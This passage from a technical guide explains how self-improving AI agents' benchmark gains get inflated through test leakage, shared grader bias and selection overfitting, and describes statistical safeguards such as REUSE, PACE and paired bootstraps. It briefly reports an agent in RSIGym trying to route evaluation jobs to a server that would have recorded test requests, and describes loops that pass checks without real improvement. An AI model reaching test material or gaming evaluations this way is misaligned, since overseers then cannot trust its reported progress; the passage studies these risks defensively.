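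Filtering with a strong model made the tests harder for all models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Filtering hurt the model used as the filter most. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking on tests filtered with the same pretrained model, and none rose. Human annotators also tended to disagree on the items that survived strong filters, so filtering made the tests more ambiguous too.

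Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset in which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored about at chance. The study had too few datasets of this kind to support a firm conclusion. It also tested small text classifiers rather than agents, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The direction should be the same, since the effect comes from selecting questions that the target model got wrong.

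If the invented team builds its benchmark from tasks that V0 failed, any change in which tasks the agent fails will tend to raise its score, even if the agent is no better. But comparing V0 with another company's agent on this benchmark would make V0 look too weak, because nobody selected tasks that the other agent had failed.

### How a test item becomes training material

Now suppose the team drew its 400 tasks fairly. Task 88 asks the agent to repair a function that counts the days between two dates, and the hidden tests include February 29. V0's repair doesn't account for leap years, so it fails.

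The harness writes a log containing the task, V0's patch and the error message from the hidden test. If the improvement process can read the log, it has the item and part of the answer. It adds the lesson "Check leap years when working with dates" to the agent's memory and generates 30 practice tasks with different function names and dates, which the next round of training uses. A search index stores a numerical representation of the log so that the agent can find it during similar tasks. If someone later notices the leak and deletes the log, the lesson, the practice tasks, the index entry and the retrained weights still remain.

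V1 passes task 88 and may have become better at handling dates. But if the improvement process fixes the particular faults behind V0's 200 failures, V1 could approach 100% on the benchmark while its success rate on the rest of the target distribution barely changes.

Mitra and Saluja tested how far lessons from failures carry over. They gave a small customer-service agent's failed attempts to a larger "teacher" model, which wrote short lessons for the agent. In a control condition, the teacher proposed lessons and kept the better ones in the same way, but did not see the attempts. On 2,997 generated decisions, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first, the agent scored 70.3% without lessons, 76.8% with the control lessons and 80.9% with the lessons from failures.

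In full conversations, the gain disappeared. The agent solved 81.6% of the tasks with the lessons and 82.9% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. The lessons did change the behavior they targeted. The number of conversations in which the agent changed the items in an order before the address fell from 6 to 0, so a test of that one mistake would have shown a clear improvement. The experiment covered only one small model, and the teacher already knew the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so other systems may learn more from their failures. Still, a team cannot assume that fixing a known failure will help on other tasks.

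A leak of this kind can come from a default setting. Mitra and Saluja mention a bug report, since closed, about ALTK-Evolve, a system that learns from an agent's own attempts. According to the report, the system's customer-service adapter collected material from test tasks by default.

### Cleaning up derived files

Removing leaked material is hard once other files depend on it. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), Christopher Meiklejohn describes a project that recognizes songs in live concert recordings. No pair of performances appeared in both its training and test sets, but performance A could appear with B in training and with C in the test.

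By the time Meiklejohn found the problem, the project had computed many other files from the leaked data. He removed 1,120 files, including 325 summaries of individual tracks and 320 sets of features from short stretches of audio. Some of these came from a second problem, an invalid rule for deciding what counted as a jam, and the surviving records do not show which problem affected each file.

Meiklejohn now treats anything derived from test data as test data, including a threshold chosen by looking at test results and a normalization that used test recordings. He also found that an integrity check had passed because the stored value and the newly computed value it compared both came from the same leaked computation.

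People can carry information across as well. A researcher who reads that the system confuses two songs and adds a rhythm feature to separate them has used the test to improve the system, even if no test recording entered the training data. (Scores and promotion decisions leak information too, and need limits of their own.)

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which an agent improves its own model and harness over up to ten rounds. A separate controller, which the agent cannot edit, runs the benchmarks. The instructions forbid the agent to look for benchmark tasks or train on anything derived from them. If it sees protected material by accident, it must record the incident and exclude the material from training and from decisions about updates. It must also record the origin of its training data in a journal.

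*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn from its benchmark failures, but only after the measurement. The software is for robots and game-playing agents that store lessons from earlier attempts. The evaluators first test the current system without letting it change. Its lessons or methods may then change in response to verified failures, and the evaluators test the revised system on a new or held-out set of sessions.

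The RSI-Env rule suits a frozen benchmark because the hypothetical team has to keep the benchmark's items unexposed until the last measurement. The PhyAgentOS rule would let the team learn from every failure, but the team would need new items after every round of learning and would have to run V0 on them to measure the gain.

The PhyAgentOS rule also doesn't specify how new the sessions must be. A session combines a task with a starting state, so a new session could be an old task with a different random seed. *S3Gym* (2026), which studies self-improvement in games, uses separate seeds for practice and evaluation and keeps the evaluation attempts out of the agent's memory and training data. With separate seeds, a higher score is evidence that the agent can handle new configurations of the same game, but little evidence about how it would do in other games.

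The RSI-Env rule is weak against accidental exposure. An agent can leave a task out of its training data, but nobody can easily check whether a task it has read influenced its next idea. Preventing the agent from accessing the tasks at all is safer.

### When the grader shares the system's errors

A benchmark of entirely new tasks can still exaggerate progress if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided development. Suppose the judge is a language model that selects which changes to keep and tends to overrate long, confident explanations. The loop will keep changes that make the agent's explanations longer and more confident, and a final grader with the same tendency will overrate those explanations too.

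Chen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let b(V) be the amount by which the development judge overrates version V, and let λ be the fraction of this bias that the final grader shares. If the rest of the final grader's error averages zero, then on average

measured gain − true gain = λ × [b(last version) − b(first version)]

λ is 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, and 1 for the same judge used in the same way.

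Suppose the invented team had used a language model to grade the 400 tasks. The development judge overrates V0 by 2 points and V3 by 12, so its bias has grown by 10 points. If the final grader shares 60% of that bias, it overstates the gain by 6 points, and the 14-point improvement from V0 to V3 would really be 8 points.

A constant bias would not affect the comparison, because it would add the same amount to both scores. The bias grows because the loop keeps changes that the judge overrates. Chen and colleagues also show that if every accepted change raises the bias by at least δ, no change lowers it, and λ is not negative, the measured gain is too high by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. Twenty changes that each add half a point would produce the 10 points in the example.

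A grader from another company may have the same bias. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a judge learned to accept certain wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too. Detecting a shared bias requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to it, such as a panel of experts, a program that checks the result directly, or a fixed set of answers with known labels.

The team can estimate the model grader's error without knowing λ. It can ask programmers to grade a random sample of solutions from V0 and V3, without telling them which version wrote each one, and compare their verdicts with the grader's. If the grader overrates V0 by about 1 point and V3 by about 7, the measured gain is about 6 points too large. The sample has to be big enough that the uncertainty in this estimate is smaller than the gain.

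The PhyAgentOS rules separate practice sessions from later test sessions, but the same verifier decides which experiences the agent should remember and whether it has completed a benchmark task. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because testing then matches ordinary use. That is reasonable if the verifier checks a simple fact, such as whether an object has moved to the right place. If the verifier is a language model, λ may be close to 1.

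Liu and colleagues report that PhyAgentOS's largest lead on StarDojo, a benchmark based on the farming game Stardew Valley, was on crafting tasks, where it scored 50.0% and the best alternative scored 23.8%. They attribute this lead to remembered recipes and to a verifier that accepts partly completed crafting sequences that simpler agents reject. If those acceptances counted toward the score, part of the lead came from more lenient grading.

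Hidden tests protect the hypothetical coding agent from most of this if its own model did not write them. A model that omits leap years from a function may also omit them from the tests.

### How to keep the two sides apart

The team should define the target distribution, then draw its 400 tasks at random from it without running any version of the agent. It could, for example, sample resolved bug reports from the kinds of repositories its customers use. If most of these are too easy, it can select harder ones by a measure independent of the agent, such as how long human programmers took. Filtering with several different models would spread the disadvantage among them, but Phang and colleagues warn that such a filter would still favor ambiguous items.

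Reviewers should also check for flawed items without seeing the agent's results. Mitra and Saluja had two model-based reviewers inspect a tool-use benchmark using only the benchmark's own materials, and finalized the list of defects before opening the results. The reviewers judged 146 of the 240 held-out items clearly defective, nearly always because the scoring would reject a correct response. A team that drew its tasks from existing benchmarks could lose a large share of them at this stage.

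Every benchmark item and training example needs a record of its source, its date, the person or program that made it, and the files it came from. Software can use these records to exclude from training anything derived, directly or indirectly, from a benchmark item, including lessons, thresholds and search indexes. The software has to write the records when it creates the files, because reconstructing them later may be impossible, as Meiklejohn found.

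Next, the team has to decide which items belong together. For concert recordings, Meiklejohn keeps all copies of a performance on one side of the split, and for stronger claims he keeps whole shows together. For programming tasks, the natural group is a repository with all its copies and forks, since two bugs in the same code often have related solutions.

The tool-use benchmark in Mitra and Saluja's study contained 200 scenarios, each in a short and a long version. They assigned whole scenarios to the held-out set, so both versions stayed together. If they had drawn the 240 held-out items at random from all 400, about 40% of them would have had their other version in the development or selection data.

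With synthetic tasks, the program that generated them matters too. One experiment in *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses training problems generated by the model gpt-oss-20b and test problems generated by a different model, Gemini-3-Flash. A gain is therefore less likely to come from familiarity with patterns in one generator's problems. However, the reported peak scores come from the training checkpoints that scored highest on the test, so the test still influenced which checkpoints were chosen.

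Duplicate checks can find material that the origin records missed, but each type of check has gaps.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Identical copies | A copy with one changed character |
| Hash after standardizing spacing and variable names | Reformatted code | Code in a different order |
| Long runs of shared words or code | Partial copies | Paraphrases and translations |
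| Similarity of numerical representations | Many paraphrases | The same idea in a very different setting |

The similarity check also produces false alarms. Comparing 400 items with 100,000 training examples means checking 40 million pairs. If the check wrongly flags one pair in 100,000, someone has to review 400 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more real matches. None of the four checks would reliably connect the lesson about leap years with task 88, because the two share hardly any text, so only the origin record would show the connection.

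Limiting access reduces the reliance on detection. The team can run the benchmark on machines that the improvement process cannot reach and share the logs only with the evaluators. Each item should start from the same stored copy of the agent, and the evaluators should discard anything the agent writes to its memory. Otherwise, the agent could use what it learned from earlier tasks on later ones.

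An experiment in *RSIGym* shows why technical limits are safer than instructions. The researchers kept the improving agent's container offline and restricted the connections its sandboxes could make. Early in the run, the agent tried to send an evaluation job to a model server in its own sandbox. The server would have recorded the incoming requests, but the network rules blocked the connection. Mitra and Saluja applied a similar separation to people by having an outside collaborator run their experiments while they kept the answer keys and did the scoring.

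Some items will still leak, and the team has to retire them. Deleting the results or moving to a new code branch does not undo the exposure. Meiklejohn sensibly retires an item only for the systems and the claims that the exposure could have influenced, so an unrelated project can still use it.

Retiring items can introduce selection bias. Suppose the team studies 40 of V0's failures and then removes them from the comparison. If V3 solved 12 of them, V0's score becomes 200 out of 360 and V3's becomes 244 out of 360. The gain falls from 14 percentage points to 12.2 because the team removed only tasks that V0 had failed and V3 could improve on.

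The team can avoid this by randomly dividing the 400 items into eight blocks of 50 before month 0. When it needs to study failures, it opens one block and retires all 50 items, including the ones the agent passed. The remaining 350 are still a random sample, and the standard error of a score grows by only about 7%.

### Using past failures as a regression suite

Many developers would object that past failures make the best tests. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Eval Harness Is a Museum* argues that a test suite written before launch covers only the problems its authors imagined, while users keep finding others. It recommends automatically turning every production failure into a permanent test, after removing duplicates.

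The post is right that a team should not throw its failures away and that a frozen benchmark can lose touch with what users need. It is less convincing when it claims that a suite of production failures is much harder to overfit because new cases keep arriving. Developers collect these cases to fix them, so passing the tests afterwards is evidence that known faults have stayed fixed, not that the system has fewer faults overall.

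Such cases belong in a *regression suite*, a collection of tests that a system should keep passing as it changes. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that retrains small language models on their production failures. The system accepts a new model only if the model passes a check on those failures and a regression test, which allows it to break no more than two cases that the old model handled correctly. Across seven test scenarios, Pioneer Agent improved performance or kept it steady, while naive retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. The regression test is valuable because a model can forget how to do other things while learning to fix its old failures.

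Chance also affects a regression suite. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, V0 passed about 600 on its first run. On a second run, the unchanged agent would fail about 150 of those 600 and pass about 150 of the tasks it had failed before. A limit of two broken cases would therefore reject it. Mitra and Saluja mention a study in which all sixteen self-improving agents lost tasks they had previously solved, but the study reported no significance tests, and many unchanged agents would have lost some tasks too.

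The hypothetical team should therefore add a case to the suite only after the repaired agent has passed it in several runs, and should rerun a failed case before concluding that the fault has returned. It can run the suite before every promotion and train on the cases freely, as long as none of them comes from the frozen benchmark. If V3 passes all 300 cases in the suite and 64% of the benchmark, the team can tell users that the 300 known faults are still fixed and that the agent solves about two thirds of new tasks.

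## Limiting what the improvement process learns from the scores

The improvement process can overfit to its selection set even if the coding agent never sees any task text, logs or hidden tests, because every promotion carries some information about which changes happened to do well on those tasks.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* separates three causes. When several proposed versions, or *candidates*, compete, part of the winner's score is usually due to luck. When a team tests many candidates, some worthless ones will probably pass. When new candidates build on earlier results, they depend on the tasks used to score them. The first two problems occur even if every decision uses new tasks, and statisticians have standard corrections for them. Those corrections do not cover the third problem, which comes from reusing the same tasks.

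### How a loop can report progress without making any

Chen and colleagues calculate what a simple improvement loop would report if none of its proposals helped. The loop scores the starting system and then N proposals on a fixed set of tasks. It accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current system's recorded score. All the systems have the same true ability, so their scores differ only by chance.

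Any of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest so far, so the i-th score sets a new record with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

With 99 proposals, the loop would accept 4.2 on average, so anyone reading the log would see about four improvements in a row. With 1,000 proposals, it would accept 6.5. If the noise in each score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the reported gain after 99 proposals averages 2.51σ, because the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51.

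Suppose the coding agent solves half of the 100 tasks in the selection set. The standard deviation of its score is then 5 points, so picking the highest scorer from 99 useless proposals would produce an average false gain of about 12.5 points. On a sealed benchmark, the same agent would show no gain on average.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The errors in the scores must be independent and come from the same continuous distribution, every candidate must be exactly as good as the starting system, and the loop must not rescore the current system before comparing it with a new candidate. In practice, candidates attempt the same tasks, so much of the error in their scores is shared. If each pair of candidates disagrees on 15 of the 100 tasks, rather than the 50 expected of unrelated systems, the average false gain falls to about 7 points. If their errors were identical, the loop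 would accept no candidates. Many real proposals also make a system worse, which makes them less likely to be accepted by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the calculation as a reference point, not a bound on what real loops do.

A team can estimate the false gain in its own loop by running a *null control*, which is the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. The coding team could, for example, submit 99 edits that only add comments to the agent's code. This would probably underestimate the false gain, because a real edit also changes which tasks the agent happens to solve. Shuffling the feedback keeps the edits realistic but requires another full run.

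### Why a significance test is not enough

A loop that promotes only candidates with statistically significant gains will still promote some worthless ones if it tests enough of them. At the usual 5% level, a worthless candidate passes about one time in 20. If the loop tests 100 such candidates independently, it will promote about five of them, and the chance that it promotes at least one is 99.4%. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 100 candidates would have to pass at the 0.05% level.

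The correction assumes that nobody used the selection set to design the candidates. A small example shows how much can go wrong if someone did. In it, 100 programs answer a test of 400 true-or-false questions at random. The tester reveals only whether each program got more than half the questions right. A developer keeps the programs that did, reverses every answer from the others, and then combines the answers of all 100 by majority vote.

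The combined program will score about 65% on this test, although it has no skill and would score 50% on new questions. Each program, after any reversal, beats 50% by about 2 percentage points through luck, and the vote combines 100 of these small advantages. The 100 yes-or-no messages have given the developer partial information about the answers.

The same trick can work even when the process sees only promotion decisions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* gives a mathematical construction in which each candidate combines a small real improvement with a random feature that has no effect on true performance. A promotion shows that the random feature happened to suit the selection set. After enough promotions, the process combines the lucky features into a candidate that passes the test with no real improvement. This works against a class of promotion rules whose thresholds rise too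 slowly as promotions accumulate. A real coding agent is unlikely to do this deliberately, but a loop that keeps whatever scored well can gradually accumulate lucky features too.

### Three ways to organize the tasks

The usual arrangement combines development data, a selection set and a sealed final benchmark. The final benchmark prevents overfitting to the selection set from inflating the reported gain, but it does not stop the overfitting itself.

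*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop with the first two parts. The loop improves an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model studies the agent's failures on 50 development questions and writes a repair. If the repair helps there, the loop tests it on 100 held-out questions and promotes it if the score does not fall. An early run gained 18 points on the development questions but only 4 on the held-out ones.

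The promotion rule is very lenient. A useless repair has at least an even chance of leaving the score unchanged or higher, and in five later runs the loop promoted 14 of the 16 repairs that reached the held-out questions. One of those runs made six promotions and finished 1 point above its starting score, having fixed seven answers and broken six. The other four gained 5 to 10 points, but those gains were measured on the same 100 questions used to approve the promotions. Nakajima acknowledges that reusing these questions for successive decisions can inflate the error rate. The bias is probably modest, because the rule rejects too few repairs to select strongly for high scores on these questions. Testing on a third set of questions, unused until the end, would have shown how large the gains were.

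A team can instead use new tasks for every decision. This removes the dependence between candidates and tasks, and the used tasks can join the development data afterwards. The team still has to correct for choosing among several candidates and for testing many times. It also needs a large supply of tasks, since twenty decisions on 400 tasks each would take 8,000, each with a reliable scoring rule.

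The remaining option is to reuse one selection set but restrict what the process learns from it. This idea goes back to two methods from 2015, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* cites both as background. The *reusable holdout*, by Dwork and colleagues, answers a series of questions about a test set using techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an answer reveals little about any single item. The *Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, runs a competition leaderboard and releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best. Unlike ordinary significance tests, both methods let people choose their next step based on earlier answers.

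### How REUSE budgets for every possible history

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* introduced REUSE in September 2026 to apply controlled reuse to self-improving systems. With an error budget of 5%, REUSE guarantees at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement, however small, on the target distribution.

For pass/fail tasks, REUSE compares each candidate with the current system using a *paired sign test*. A task is a win if the candidate passes and the current system fails, and a loss if the reverse happens. Tasks on which the two agree are ignored. If the candidate is no better than the current system, each remaining task has at most a 50% chance of being a win. With 10 wins and 2 losses, the p-value is the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 fair coin tosses, or 1.9%.

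The improvement process never receives these counts. It is told only whether REUSE promoted a candidate and, if so, which one. It can use its development data without restriction.

This restriction makes the guarantee possible. Suppose the starting system, the development data and all the process's random choices are fixed. The candidates it proposes then depend only on the sequence of promotion decisions, which is all it learns from the selection set. One could in principle list every possible sequence, and the candidates the process would propose after each, before looking at any selection tasks. Every comparison on that list is therefore an ordinary test of a candidate that does not depend on the tasks. If the error budget covers the entire list, it also covers the comparisons the loop actually makes.

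Let α be the total error budget, t the round, p the number of promotions so far, and K the number of candidates in each round. REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways that p of the earlier t − 1 rounds could have ended in a promotion. Each of those promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives a factor of K^p, and the current round adds another factor of K. The terms t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) divide the budget among rounds and promotion counts so that the total never exceeds α, however long the run lasts.

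Suppose the coding team is at round 10, has made 2 promotions, tests 4 candidates per round and allows a total error of 5%. There are C(9, 2) = 36 ways to place the two promotions and 4² = 16 ways to assign them to candidates, so 576 histories could have led to this point. With 4 candidates after each, REUSE has to cover 2,304 comparisons for this combination of round and promotion count. The allowance is

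δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 64) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸

REUSE splits this allowance between the sign test and a lower bound for the size of the gain. If the split is equal, the sign test gets about 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. A candidate with no losses then needs 27 wins, because the chance of a fair coin landing heads 27 times in a row is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, while the chance of 26 in a row is about twice that and exceeds the test's share. In the first round, 10 wins with no losses would have been enough.

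Most candidates also lose some tasks. If a candidate and the current agent disagree on 60 tasks, the candidate must win at least 52 and lose no more than 8 to be promoted. On a selection set of 400 tasks, that is a net gain of at least 11 points from a single promotion. The invented agent never gained more than 6 points in three months, so at this stage REUSE would reject almost every real improvement.

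A larger selection set makes smaller gains detectable. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly √(2d ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which the two systems disagree. With the δ calculated above and 15% disagreement, the smallest detectable improvement is about 12 points for 400 tasks and 2.4 points for 10,000.

The team can also use the selection set less often. If it picks one candidate on development data before each test, K falls to 1, and rounds that do not use the selection set do not count towards t. On the fourth such test, after two promotions, a candidate with no losses needs only 15 wins. It therefore makes sense to combine several small changes that look promising on development data and test them together.

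The guarantee holds only if the team ensures that the selection tasks are an independent sample from the target distribution and that nothing except the decisions reaches the improvement process. If a developer reads the selection logs and suggests what to try next, the list of possible histories is no longer complete, so the guarantee fails.

### Testing REUSE on forest data

The researchers tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset that describes patches of forest by features such as elevation and soil type. The task was to recognize one type of tree cover. In each round, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program, such as a different model type or learning rate. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers ran every method with 30 random seeds at each size.

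They tested each promotion on another 50,000 examples that no method could access, and counted it as false if accuracy on those examples did not rise. The table shows five of the eight methods. The promotion counts are for the smaller evaluation set, and the gains are measured on the 50,000 examples, in percentage points.

| Promotion rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Final gain, 2,000 examples | Final gain, 10,000 examples |
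|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive gain | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Same rule, starting from one of the four best earlier systems | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions in 30 runs and still matched the final accuracy of the rule that kept the highest score. This result cannot confirm the 5% limit precisely, because a method with exactly a 5% risk per run would have a 21% chance of making no false promotions in 30 runs. The mathematical proof is stronger support for the guarantee.

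Much of the gap between 7.02 and 2.35 points comes from REUSE's screening of candidates, so the whole gap can't be credited to its error accounting. The Bonferroni rule tested candidates on the evaluation set in every round and divided its error budget equally among 1,600 potential comparisons. REUSE first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A version of REUSE that used the evaluation set every round averaged 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples, fewer than the Bonferroni rule's 1.3. A Bonferroni rule with the same screening might also have done well.

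The Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, even though it ignores the dependence that REUSE was designed to control. So the experiment does not show that this dependence caused errors that an ordinary correction for repeated testing would not prevent. The dependence may cause such errors in a longer run, or with a proposer that exploits its feedback more skillfully than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

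Keeping the highest score led to a false promotion about one time in five, yet the final column shows that the resulting systems were as accurate as REUSE's. Most of the mistakes were small, and real improvements outweighed them. A team that only wants a good final system might reasonably accept this error rate, but one that presents its promotion log as a record of improvements should not, because about a fifth of the entries would be wrong.

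REUSE can also certify a minimum total improvement by adding up the lower bounds for its promotions. In a later set of 10 runs with 2,000 examples, the certified improvement averaged only 0.74 points, while the improvement on the held-out examples averaged 6.38. Showing that every promotion was an improvement is evidently much easier than showing how large the improvements were.

All of these results come from one classification task, on which the researchers could retrain and score the program thousands of times. They name coding agents as a natural next step, but a selection set of 10,000 coding tasks would be harder to collect and take longer to run.

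### PACE and the cost of each test

REUSE runs every candidate it tests on the whole selection set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It presents tasks to the candidate and the current system in pairs and treats the results as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, each loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

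If the candidate is no better than the current system, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE therefore promotes a candidate once its stake reaches 20. This takes eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss. If the tasks run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

This 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless candidates could still promote up to five of them on average. The limit also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the tasks. Being able to stop at any time makes it safe to check one candidate's results repeatedly, but not to design the next candidate in response to them. ZayxShawn treats the effect of that reuse as something to measure by experiment.

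The experiments changed the prompts of small Qwen2.5 language models over time. Each loop reused 40 development questions, and 120 separate questions were used to check whether a promotion had helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a known, large improvement. A rule that accepted any higher score made 3.0 to 3.4 promotions per run, 30–42% of them false. PACE made one promotion per run, which removed the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about 18% fewer question evaluations.

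In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. The simple rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72–100% were false, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points. PACE promoted almost nothing. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE's caution led to a smaller gain, 14 points compared with 18 for the simple rule.

These results fit the theory, but they come from only five seeds per condition, and 120 questions are too few to classify slight improvements reliably. The Covertype study used a simpler relative instead of PACE, an ordinary 5% significance test for every candidate on the full evaluation set. This test made 4 false promotions out of 193, far fewer than the per-candidate limit would allow over so many tests, probably because most proposed changes made the program clearly worse and had little chance of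 passing by luck.

PACE suits a team whose main expense is running the agent and which can tolerate an occasional false promotion. To limit the risk of false promotions over the whole run, a team also needs a total error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes the Statistical Gödel Machine, which uses a betting-style test for each change and spreads a fixed error budget over the run. According to *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, the method's guarantee still assumes that candidates are independent of the test data.

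### How much overfitting happens in practice

Mathematical results about reuse usually consider the worst case, in which someone uses every answer to exploit the test. Ordinary researchers do not work like that, and their reuse seems to do less harm. Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and of competitions on the website Kaggle found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts (Recht and colleagues, 2019; Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* also cites Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), who examine AI research agents, as evidence that reuse often does less harm than theory allows.

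The Covertype results are consistent with theirs. After 200 rounds of keeping the highest score, the reused set of 2,000 examples overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points, while the real improvement was about 7 points. A set of 10,000 examples overstated it by 0.15 points. These results suggest that a selection score can remain informative after repeated reuse.

Reusing small sets is much riskier. In the CoEvoBench run described earlier, which used 51 selection tasks, the final candidate's score fell by almost half on the test tasks. Self-improving agents often have selection sets of about this size because running an agent on long tasks is expensive. An agent can also try more variants in a day than a research group would in a year, and it may read detailed results for every task. The evidence from human researchers therefore supports reusing large test sets with limited feedback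 more than it supports reusing 50 tasks with full logs.

A run in *RSIGym* shows how hard it can be to tell selection effects from ordinary noise. Claude Opus 5, acting as the researcher, tried to improve a smaller model at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It could change only the training data and had no access to the public internet. It built about 2,600 examples of agents attempting tasks, trained nine versions of the model and evaluated seven of them. The version it submitted scored 0.101 in development but 0.079 in the official evaluation, where the starting system scored 0.105.

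The run's development score of 0.101 came from one attempt at each of 89 tasks, 9 of which the model solved. The official evaluation used three attempts at each of the same tasks, and 21 of 267 succeeded, which gives a score of 0.079. At that rate, one would expect 7 successes in 89 attempts, and a difference of 2 is well within chance. Choosing among seven noisy scores may also have contributed to the drop. Copied tasks are an unlikely explanation, because the run passed all three checks for misconduct, including a search for overlap between the training data and the test tasks.

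The comparison with the starting system is also uncertain, at 21 successes against 28. The run does show, however, that a single development evaluation of this size cannot guide decisions about gains of a few points. The official tasks were the ones the researcher had used in development, so the final score corrected for luck in a particular attempt but not for any luck in how well the version suited those tasks.

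### Keeping the final benchmark out of the decisions

The invented team must be just as careful with its frozen benchmark. Suppose it develops three agents in parallel, measures all of them at month 9 and reports only the best score. If the agents are equally good and their errors are independent, that score will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, or 2.1 points with 400 tasks and a success rate near 50%. The team has used the benchmark as a selection set, even though the improvement process received no scores. It should choose among the agents on the actual selection set and run only the chosen one on the benchmark, or report all three results.

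Even the total scores at months 3 and 6 can influence the improvement process. If the developers see that V2 gained only 2 points and change the process in response, V3 depends partly on the benchmark. The effect of two such scores is likely to be small, because one total score carries far less information than 400 separate results. The evaluators can easily avoid it by running the benchmark on schedule and keeping the scores to themselves until month 9, while the developers use the selection set to follow progress. If managers insist on an interim result, the evaluators can agree in advance to report only whether the score has fallen by more than a stated amount.

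## Comparing two versions with a paired bootstrap

Between months 0 and 3, the invented agent went from solving 200 of the frozen benchmark's 400 tasks to solving 224, a gain of 6 percentage points. Another 400 tasks from the same target distribution would probably have given a different gain, and the team needs to know how much the gain would vary. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the evaluators can count the tasks on which both succeeded or both failed.

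| | V1 solved | V1 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 solved | 174 | 26 | 200 |
| V0 failed | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 224 | 176 | 400 |

V1 solved 50 tasks that V0 had failed, and failed 26 that V0 had solved. The other 324 results were the same. A task's *paired difference* is V1's score minus V0's score, which is +1 for the 50 tasks gained, −1 for the 26 lost and 0 for the rest. The average is (50 − 26)/400, or +6.0 percentage points.

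### The algorithm

A *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty in this average by drawing new samples from the 400 tasks themselves.

1. For each task, subtract V0's score from V1's score.
2. Draw 400 of these differences at random with replacement, so that the same task can come up more than once.
3. Record the average of the 400 drawn differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages.
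5. Sort the averages and read the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

For V0 and V1, the interval runs from about 1.75 to 10.25 points. It lies entirely above zero, so the team has good evidence that V1 is better, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The team must draw with replacement, because otherwise every draw would contain the same 400 differences and give the same average. A typical draw with replacement leaves out about 37% of the tasks and repeats some of the others. The spread of the 10,000 averages approximates the spread the team would see if it collected many fresh sets of 400 tasks.

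The method uses saved scores, so it needs no further agent runs. Repeating the calculation with 10,000 draws usually moves the ends of the interval by less than a tenth of a point. More draws would reduce that error but would not narrow the interval, because the evidence still comes from 400 tasks.

For a plain average of pass/fail results, a formula gives almost the same answer. If g is the number of tasks gained, l the number lost and n the total, the standard error of the paired difference is

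√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n = √(76 − 24²/400) / 400 = 0.0216

or 2.16 points. The normal approximation extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to each side of +6.0, which gives 1.8 to 10.2. The bootstrap is more useful when a benchmark has a complicated score or structure for which no simple formula exists.

### From Efron to current practice

Efron introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) as a general way to estimate the uncertainty of a statistic. His examples included the sample median, a classifier's error rate and regression parameters.

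Machine translation researchers had a similar need. Their standard score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. It is calculated over a whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the usual standard error does not apply. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, solved this by redrawing sentences, computing BLEU for both systems on each redrawn set, and recording which system scored higher.

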